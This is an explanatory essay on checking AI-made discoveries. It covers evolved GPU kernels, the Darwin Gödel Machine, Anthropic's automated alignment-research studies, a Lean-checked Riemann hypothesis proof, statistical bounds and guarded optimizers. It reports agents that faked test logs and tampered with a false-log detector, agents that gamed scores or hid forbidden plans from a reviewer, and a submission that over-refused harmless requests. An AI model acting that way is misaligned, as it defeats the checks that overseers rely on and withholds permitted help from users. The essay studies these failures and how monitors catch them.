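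Lange and colleagues also built a stricter evaluator that runs each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in more than one way. On the new tasks, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Language models screen the candidates for errors before the tests, but they were right only 73% to 82% of the time in small trials, so whether a kernel is accepted still depends on the tests on real hardware.

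Failed attempts to reproduce the results revealed the fault, and reading the kernels helped identify it. But Sakana AI had released more than 17,000 kernels, more than anyone was likely to read. It would have been simpler to check whether a hundredfold speed-up was plausible, which requires some knowledge of the hardware but no understanding of how the kernel works. The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, has since added a guideline for this kind of check, along with better tasks and tests, in *KernelBench v0.1*.

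Other researchers still check the kernels in Sakana AI's archive before relying on them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with the archive's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest archived kernel with a passing grade and reviewed its code. If it gamed the test or just called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

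### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are impossible for almost any interesting change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test in which the program makes the change, tries some programming tasks and records how many it solves.

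The program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model view files, edit them and run commands. The agent can rewrite this code, but the model stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants so far. That agent looks at records of its own attempts, chooses what to improve and produces a modified copy of itself. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive.

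A run took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 tasks used during a search on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. It rose less on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so part of the gain was specific to the tasks used to select the agent.

Much of the improvement carried over to new conditions. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original's score on Polyglot, although the one evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The changes are also easy to understand. For example, the evolved agents could replace a few lines without rewriting a whole file, and they made several attempts at a task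 and picked the best.

The design assumes that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving itself. But an agent that programs well may still produce poor descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

A separate experiment shows how the test can fail. Agents sometimes produced a log showing that tests they had never run had passed, and then treated the log as real. The researchers wrote a score that measured how often this happened and asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve it. Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem. But Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that in some cases the agent interfered with the detection of false logs, despite instructions not to, and that one of these versions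 got a perfect score.

The score couldn't have revealed this, however often the test was repeated, because a broken detector and an honest agent would both give a count of zero false logs. The researchers found the problem by reading the code, which was practical because the archive records every change and a run makes only 80 new agents. A second detector that the agent couldn't affect would probably have caught it too.

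Sakana AI says it caught the problem easily this time but that preventing it will take more work. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system a part it cannot modify that could evaluate and stop the rest. They had already prevented the agent from changing the archive or the choice of parents, but it could still change some of what the score for false logs depended on. The same weakness can affect AI agents that run whole experiments, which involve far more code to read.

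## AI agents that invent training methods

AI agents built on language models can now run a whole machine learning experiment. They read earlier papers, propose a method, write the code, train a model and decide what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that nine such agents had invented training methods that produced far better results than its researchers had achieved with published methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

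Most of these methods control which examples a model trains on, in what order, and how much weight each label gets, without changing the optimizer.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

The agents worked on a problem from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. If a model becomes better than people at some task, the people who train it will sometimes give it wrong labels, and a model that copies the labels will copy the mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak model, instead of people, labels the training examples. A stronger model learns without seeing the correct labels, which the researchers keep for testing it.

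In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" and "student" are the accuracies of the two models, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

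Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. In the example, the student's accuracy would then be 64.6%. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, which would raise the accuracy to 79.4%.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace. The agents shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. The search took five days, or 800 hours of agent time in total, and cost about $18,000.

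The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Stricter guidance also hurt progress. When the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, agents rushed into full experiments on ideas they could have tested first with fewer resources.

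The comparison with the two researchers is uneven, because they only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search, and some of the 0.97 may reflect lucky choices. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is probably too large to be mostly luck, but results on held-out tasks are stronger evidence.

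### A method that corrects the teacher's labels

One of the discovered methods, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It works as follows:

1. Before any training, the program asks the strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders of the answers. This gives a first estimate for each example and a measure of how stable the estimate is.
2. The program estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. It takes into account how confident the teacher is, how stable the strong model's opinion is and whether the two agree. It needs no correct labels for this, because it looks for the error rates that best account for the labels the teacher gave.
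3. It combines the first estimate with the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule, to get a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions then replace the first estimates. The program goes through this cycle twice.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 65% of the time when B is better. Then

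P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.65) ≈ 0.59

The new label slightly favours A, which disagrees with the teacher's label. If the teacher were more reliable on such examples, with rates of 10% and 90%, the probability would fall to 0.21 and the new label would favour B.

A statistician would recognise most of this. EM, or expectation–maximisation, is a standard technique for estimating hidden quantities by alternating between two kinds of guess. People can see what each step does and why it should help, which they could not do for AutoML-Zero's sine formula for the learning rate.

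### Overlap Density

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, but they call Overlap Density, which scored 0.75, "alien". They can follow what it does, so by "alien" they seem to mean that people would not have thought of it.

The method trains the student on only half of the examples. To choose them, it uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the strong model represents each text internally. An example gets a high score if

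- a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding
- examples with similar embeddings have the same label
- there are many examples with similar embeddings
- the teacher was fairly sure of its label but not too sure, ideally about 89%.

The first two signals favour labels that fit the way the strong model already groups texts. The last is odder. According to the notes in the pseudocode, a very confident label may come from a shortcut and a very uncertain one may be noise. But another of the agents' methods, MDL Curriculum, starts by training on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, on the theory that these are the cleanest. It scored 0.68. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither helps much in predicting which method would do better. Wen, Qiu and colleagues don't report how much each of the four signals contributes, so the preference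 for 89% may not matter.

They explain five methods in detail, with scores between 0.62 and 0.93. The one that reached 0.97 is not among them.

A long search could also add so many tricks that nobody can understand the resulting method. The researchers measured complexity by counting the lines of code and the lines in a shorter summary of each method, and by having Claude rate it. Complexity rose with the scores early in the search, then levelled off while the scores kept rising. The agents usually tested their methods by removing components and dropped the ones that didn't help. In the search that produced Lion, by contrast, most of the code was redundant.

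### Mathematics, code and a production model

The researchers then tested the two best methods from chat on new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still about double the human-tuned result. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much worse for code.

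The results were worse at production scale. The team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave this failure as much weight as the agents' success.

Anthropic's two accounts disagree about which method the team tried on a production model. The shorter one says it was the agents' most effective method, while the technical report says it was EM Posterior, which scored well below the best. If the technical report is right, nobody has published a production-model test of the 0.97 method, and the failure is little evidence about how that method would perform.

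The technical report also gives a likely reason for the failure. On the production data, the untrained model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, so the first step of EM Posterior added little information. In the example above, replacing the 70% with 50% gives a probability of 0.38 for A, which is a softer version of the teacher's verdict. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they questioned the model too crudely, by making it choose with a single letter and no reasoning. They haven't tested a better way, but they know which step to work on.

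### Entries that gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem by exploiting accidental patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring, much as some programs did in the two systems involving Sakana AI. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after the team patched the old ones. The team used only the chat task for the main search because agents found too many ways to exploit the other two tasks.

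On maths and code, some methods that relied on accidental patterns also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests. These tests used problems from the same field that were harder or came from another source, but the same patterns occurred in them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend tests on entirely new datasets. Their transfer of methods from chat to maths and code is such a test, because methods developed on chat could not have picked up tricks specific to the other tasks.

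### Alien science and legibility

Even if agents search honestly, they could produce a method that nobody can check, a possibility Anthropic calls "alien science". The researchers say they can still understand the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for results. At that point, they write, "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", meaning that researchers would keep whatever raised the score.

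They propose legibility training as a remedy, which would train agents to produce work that people can follow. They describe it in one sentence and offer no design or experiment. The most obvious version would reward an agent when human readers approve of its explanations.

With that version, explanations could become easier to read and believe without becoming more accurate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, identify the same problem in automated research more generally. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that training on human approval makes research look right to its reviewers. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A stricter reward would depend on whether a reader could use the explanation to predict the result of a new experiment.

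*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has since trained models to write more clearly by rewarding text that meets criteria matched to human experts' judgement. This should make reports easier to check, but a clearly written report can still describe a flawed experiment.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on 28 August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not use answers copied from a stronger model.

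This time, before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the result. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. These requirements make the methods easier to follow without training the agents to be legible.

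The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score. It was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. With just two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

| Behaviour | Example of what the agents tried to prevent | Gap closed |
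|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | agreeing to a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information | 57% |
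| Power seeking | harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | confident answers to unknown questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The methods were mostly variations on published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. The winning method for deception is clever but easy to understand. It trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. For example, one prompt gives Australia's capital as Sydney and the other gives it as Canberra. The model has to correct the first and carry on from the second. Without the prompts with true statements, it might learn to contradict everything.

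Unlike in the first study, complexity kept rising throughout each search. Later methods were more complex and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage, complexity was only weakly related to score. The extra parts may therefore have contributed little.

### From benchmarks to audits and larger models

For all ten behaviours, models trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The strictest test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model writes new scenarios and talks with the model being tested to provoke the bad behaviour. The same model or another one then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On this test, trained models did better than untrained ones for almost every behaviour.

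The size of the improvement varied a lot. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect score and close to the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A middling method from the deception search scored 5.4 in the audit, about as good as the winner. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited only four methods for each behaviour, so they can't say whether progress stopped. But this is what one would see if the second half of the search had improved the benchmark scores and little else, as in the meta-overfitting that the Lion team found.

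The number of benchmarks also mattered. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also found methods that produced no average gain on other benchmarks.

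All ten winning methods in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lowered the model's score on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and the paper reported that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that the methods "largely" preserved general capability, and removes "reliably" from the title.

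A model can also appear safe by refusing too many requests. In a separate search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission had more than twice the winner's score, but it also refused more harmless requests than the untrained model did. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected the submission automatically. Excessive refusal was at least one of the reasons for 69 of the 73 rejections in that search.

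Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is a better result on a commercial model than the first study achieved, but the search used the same audit to score its candidates, so the audit was not an independent test. The result also covers only the ten behaviours, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

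### Comparison with human ideas

The researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours from 28 people, each of whom had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had published a paper on the relevant behaviour. These contributors had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with 20% for the human ideas, according to Anthropic.

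As in the first study, the conditions were unequal. People submitted an idea and never saw a result, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this and don't treat the results as a direct comparison. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea share the same core approach of training the model to give its own honest answer whether or not it is under pressure. An expert with a few rounds of feedback might have closed much of the gap.

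In a fairer experiment, agents started from a human expert's idea in 30 runs and chose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. In this setting, at least, the experts' ideas added little to what the agents could find in the literature.

The researchers also tried to push the agents away from familiar ideas by rejecting any proposal that a language model judged too predictable. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but the scores did not show how differently the methods would perform in the audits. There, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, while the unusual method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

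A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. A written explanation is useful only if somebody checks it against the code and the agent's working. Other copies of Claude did most of this checking.

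### Who designs the tests

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the hard part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied agents designing evaluations and found that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas for them. This is compatible with the August study's finding that human ideas didn't help, because people had already chosen the benchmarks there. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at finding where scores have been gamed in research.

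Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over the design of tests too. People invented the measure "performance gap recovered", and agents only optimised it. If agents invented the measure as well, any flaw in it would spread to every method they developed with it, and people might find that flaw harder to spot than one in a measure they had designed themselves. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, so ten papers that agree may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

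Some of these flaws could be easy to miss even though they are trivial to fix. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file's name, it can infer that it is being tested and behave well. A reviewer who checked only the experiment's design and statistics would miss this flaw.

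## What can be checked without understanding

If people can write down exactly what a correct result is, a computer can check a machine's discovery against that definition for every case at once, even if nobody understands the discovery. People can check some AI discoveries this way, but not the claim that a learning procedure learns well, for which they have to rely on weaker checks.

### Multiplying out

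AlphaEvolve's matrix result is a good example of an exact check. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the answer C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a scheme that needs only seven:

p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁

p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)

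p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂

p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅, c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ and c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. It is hard to see at a glance why this should work, but anyone can multiply it out. For c₁₁, the four parts are

p₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂

p₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁

−p₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂

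p₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

and everything cancels except a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Three more expansions prove the scheme for all 2 × 2 matrices.

The expansion never swaps the order of two factors, so the entries can be matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, and using Strassen's scheme on both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's scheme for matrices of complex numbers takes 48. Other known schemes also use fewer than 49, but Novikov and colleagues point out that people can't apply those repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

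Checking the 48 products works the same way but involves more terms. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A by a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B, and each of the 16 entries of C is a weighted sum of the products. In each entry of C, every term aᵢbⱼ must have a coefficient of one if it belongs there and zero if it doesn't. That gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Novikov and colleagues rounded the weights to whole numbers and halves, so the equations hold exactly, not just to several decimal places.

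The program that found the scheme is much harder to explain. AlphaEvolve produced it by rewriting an ordinary training loop to add random noise, a limit on large values that rises and falls in cycles, and a step called "hallucination" that overwrites some of the weights at random. It is unclear how much each change helped, but that doesn't affect whether the scheme is correct.

The check doesn't show that 48 is the fewest multiplications possible, or that the scheme is fast on a real chip. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) later improved the scheme with a version that doesn't use complex numbers. It also converts AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix into one with only rational weights, using the scheme's symmetries.

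An exact evaluator is no help with cases it leaves out. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number n, but scored its programs only on perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but when one was tested on other values of n, it was optimal for only some.

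### Seventeen million lines of Lean

In November 2026, computers checked a much larger result in a similar way. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every s with ζ(s) = 0, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

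Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel can ignore the 17 million lines and read only the statement they prove.

The statement was already in Lean's mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people put it there, well before anyone had a proof to fit it to. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what the community checked within a day of the release:

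- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several kernels accepted the proof, including some that outside programmers had written in other languages.

Two of those kernels come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The kernels also worked from an exported copy that couldn't run code, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered with them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's test for false logs had no such protection, because the agent could edit part of the detector.

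*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been drafting a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version is 265 pages long and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Philosophers disagree about whether a proof too long for anyone to survey gives people knowledge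 of the theorem, but the theorem is no longer in doubt.

A readable proof can still be wrong. At about the same time, according to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### Why nobody can prove that a rule learns well

Before Lean can certify an update rule, someone has to write down what the rule is supposed to achieve. The obvious statement, that it learns well on every task, is false for every rule. Suppose a rule trains a model to sort photographs into cats and dogs, and the model answers "cat" for some photograph outside the training set. Another possible task has the same training examples, but the right answer for that photograph is "dog". The rule receives the same data in both cases, so the model it trains is wrong in one of them. Mathematicians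 have developed this argument into the no-free-lunch theorems.

Real tasks are not like that. Photographs of similar animals usually have the same label, and a good learning rule uses such regularities. But nobody can write a formula that picks out the tasks people will care about, so the kernel has nothing to check.

Some narrower claims can be proved. Kingma and Ba derived a limit on how far Adam can move a weight in one step, and theorists have identified the constrained optimization problem that Lion solves. A computer can also check that a fast kernel computes the same function as a slow one. These results are useful to engineers because they rule out particular failures, but they don't show that an algorithm will train a better language model than its rivals, which is usually the reason for adopting it.

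### What 57 tasks can establish

Even without a specification, people can test a rule on a sample of tasks and calculate how inaccurate the result might be. Suppose each task gives a score between 0 and 1. Let S be the rule's average score on n tasks drawn independently at random, and μ its average over all the tasks that could have been drawn. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, bounds the probability that S and μ differ by more than a given amount, and it requires no knowledge of how the rule works.

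Write Xᵢ for the score on task i minus μ. For any positive number λ, S exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when e^(λ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) is at least e^(λnε). A quantity that is never negative can only rarely be much larger than its average, so

P(S − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λX₁)] × … × E[e^(λXₙ)]

The average splits into separate factors because the tasks are independent. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼. The whole bound is therefore e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). It is smallest when λ = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). Doubling it to include scores that are too low gives

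P( |S − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With 57 tasks, the number of Atari games behind Disco57, ε is √(3.69/114), or 0.18. A rule that averages 0.70 on them could have a true average anywhere from 0.52 to 0.88.

That margin applies to one rule chosen before the test. If a search scores 25,000 candidates, about as many as the Lion search evaluated, some will do well by luck. For 95% confidence that no score is misleading, each score can have at most a 0.05/25,000 chance of being misleading, or two in a million. The logarithm then becomes ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and the margin nearly doubles.

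| What the result has to cover | Margin with 57 tasks | Tasks needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen in advance | ±0.18 | about 740 |
| The best of 25,000 candidates | ±0.35 | about 2,760 |
| Any string of 1,800 bits | useless | about 250,000 |

The last row is there because the calculation for 25,000 candidates assumes a list drawn up before testing. An evolutionary search breeds new candidates from the ones that scored well on the same tasks, so a safe calculation has to include every candidate the search could have reached. Thompson's circuits had 1,800 bits, and the margin for 57 tasks would be ±3.3, which is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. The margin is smaller for shorter programs because there are fewer of them. With 100 bits, about 14,600 tasks would be enough for ±0.05. This gives some support to the Lion team's intuition that simpler programs are more likely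 to generalise.

Testing the winner again takes much less work. Once the search is over, running its single best rule on 57 fresh tasks brings the margin back to ±0.18. These tasks can be used this way only once, because using them to pick the best of ten finalists widens the margin to ±0.23.

Hoeffding's margins are wide because they allow for the most scattered scores possible. If a rule's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.03 for 57 tasks. A rule with a good average can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. If it never fails in 57 independent runs, its failure rate could still be 5%, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

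### Learned optimizers and the sampling assumption

A neural-network optimizer such as VeLO doesn't come from a list of candidates, because meta-training adjusts its numbers continuously. PAC-Bayes bounds were made for this situation. Before using any of the tasks, researchers fix a probability distribution P over possible optimizers. Meta-training produces another distribution, Q, which favours optimizers that did well, and the user draws one from Q at random. With 95% confidence, the average true score of optimizers drawn from Q falls short of their average measured score by at most

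√( [ KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n / 0.05) ] / 2n )

where KL(Q, P) measures how far meta-training moved Q away from P. If P gives 25,000 programs equal weight and Q settles on one of them, KL is ln(25,000), or 10.1, and the margin for 57 tasks is 0.37. That is close to the earlier figure of 0.35, and it holds however the search chose its program from the 25,000. An optimizer with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers can move a long way from P, which makes the bound useless unless there are a great many tasks or the optimizer still works when somebody perturbs its numbers.

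*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) calculates bounds of this type for families of similar problems. Earlier guarantees by Sucker and Ochs covered only updates of a particular form, such as a gradient step with learned settings, but this method works with existing learned optimizers of other designs.

All of these calculations assume that the tested tasks are independent. Ten image collections that share most of their photographs provide little more evidence than one. The calculations also assume that future tasks come from the same source as the tested ones. This is harder to defend, because nobody can draw a random sample of the uses people will find for an optimizer in the next ten years. Even if VeLO had done just as well on a thousand more small tasks, its users would still have had to train a large model to find out how it performed on one.

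### Optimizers with a fallback

A guard needs no assumption about future tasks, because it checks the optimizer's progress while the optimizer is running. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, pair a learned optimizer with a conventional method that provably reaches a solution. Let T(x) be the point that the conventional method would move to from x. If T leaves a point where it is, that point is a solution, so the length of T's next step indicates how much work remains. At each step the learned optimizer proposes a point y, and the guard accepts it if

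‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ α μ

Here α is slightly below one and μ is a reference value based on the progress so far. If y fails the test, the algorithm moves to T(x) instead.

For example, if the loss is ½x² and the conventional method is gradient descent with a step size of ½, then T(x) = x/2. From x = 8, T would move 4, which sets μ to 4. With α at 0.99, the limit on T's next step is 3.96. If the learned optimizer proposes x = 6, T's next step from there would be 3, so the guard accepts the proposal. If it proposes x = −20, T's next step would be 10, so the guard rejects the proposal and moves to x = 4.

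The proof that the guarded method converges has two cases. If the guard keeps accepting learned steps forever, μ shrinks to zero, and the remaining work shrinks with it. If the guard accepts only finitely many, the conventional method eventually runs alone, and its own convergence theorem applies. Neither case depends on what is inside the learned optimizer. In one example with an unfamiliar kind of data, the guard intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

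Heaton and colleagues' guarantee is for convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) built a simpler guard and used it on small neural networks. It compares the loss after the learned optimizer's update with the loss after an SGD update, and keeps the update that gives the lower loss. They prove convergence to the minimum when the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and say that in other cases the method reaches a local minimum.

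In practice they let both optimizers take ten steps from the same point, then compared them on ten fresh batches of data. They couldn't compare after every step, because the learned optimizer usually began by making the loss considerably worse. The algorithm throws away half of the steps it computes. If calculating a gradient takes about three times as much computation as calculating a loss, a guarded run takes roughly 2.7 times as much as an unguarded one, although the two branches can run in parallel.

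The learned optimizer was at first faster than SGD on the task it had been meta-trained for, but it started to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The guarded version switched to SGD and kept improving. Heaton and colleagues' guard also prevented the divergence, but lost much of the early speed.

On an unfamiliar data set, however, the guarded optimizer began to diverge after 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspect that the loss was by then so low that ten batches were no longer enough to determine which update was better, so the guard too often accepted a bad one. Their theorem assumes that updates are compared on the whole loss, but the program estimated that loss from batches. Using more batches near the end should reduce the problem, but would take more computation.

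A guard also limits what the learned optimizer can do. VeLO's loss sometimes rises before a sharp drop at the end of a run, and a guard based on loss would probably treat the rise as a failure. Both guards protect only the loss the optimizer is minimising. A run can converge and still produce a model that behaves badly on anything the loss doesn't cover.

### Equal scores, different models

One source of such behaviour is that several models often fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both equal the right answer throughout the training data. Any weights that add up to one then give perfect predictions. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount here, so the difference between them stays the same. A run starting from (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and one starting from (−0.3, 0.3) ends at (0.2, 0.8). No test on data like the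 training data can distinguish these two models, but if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 in a later example, the first predicts 0.8 and the second 0.2.

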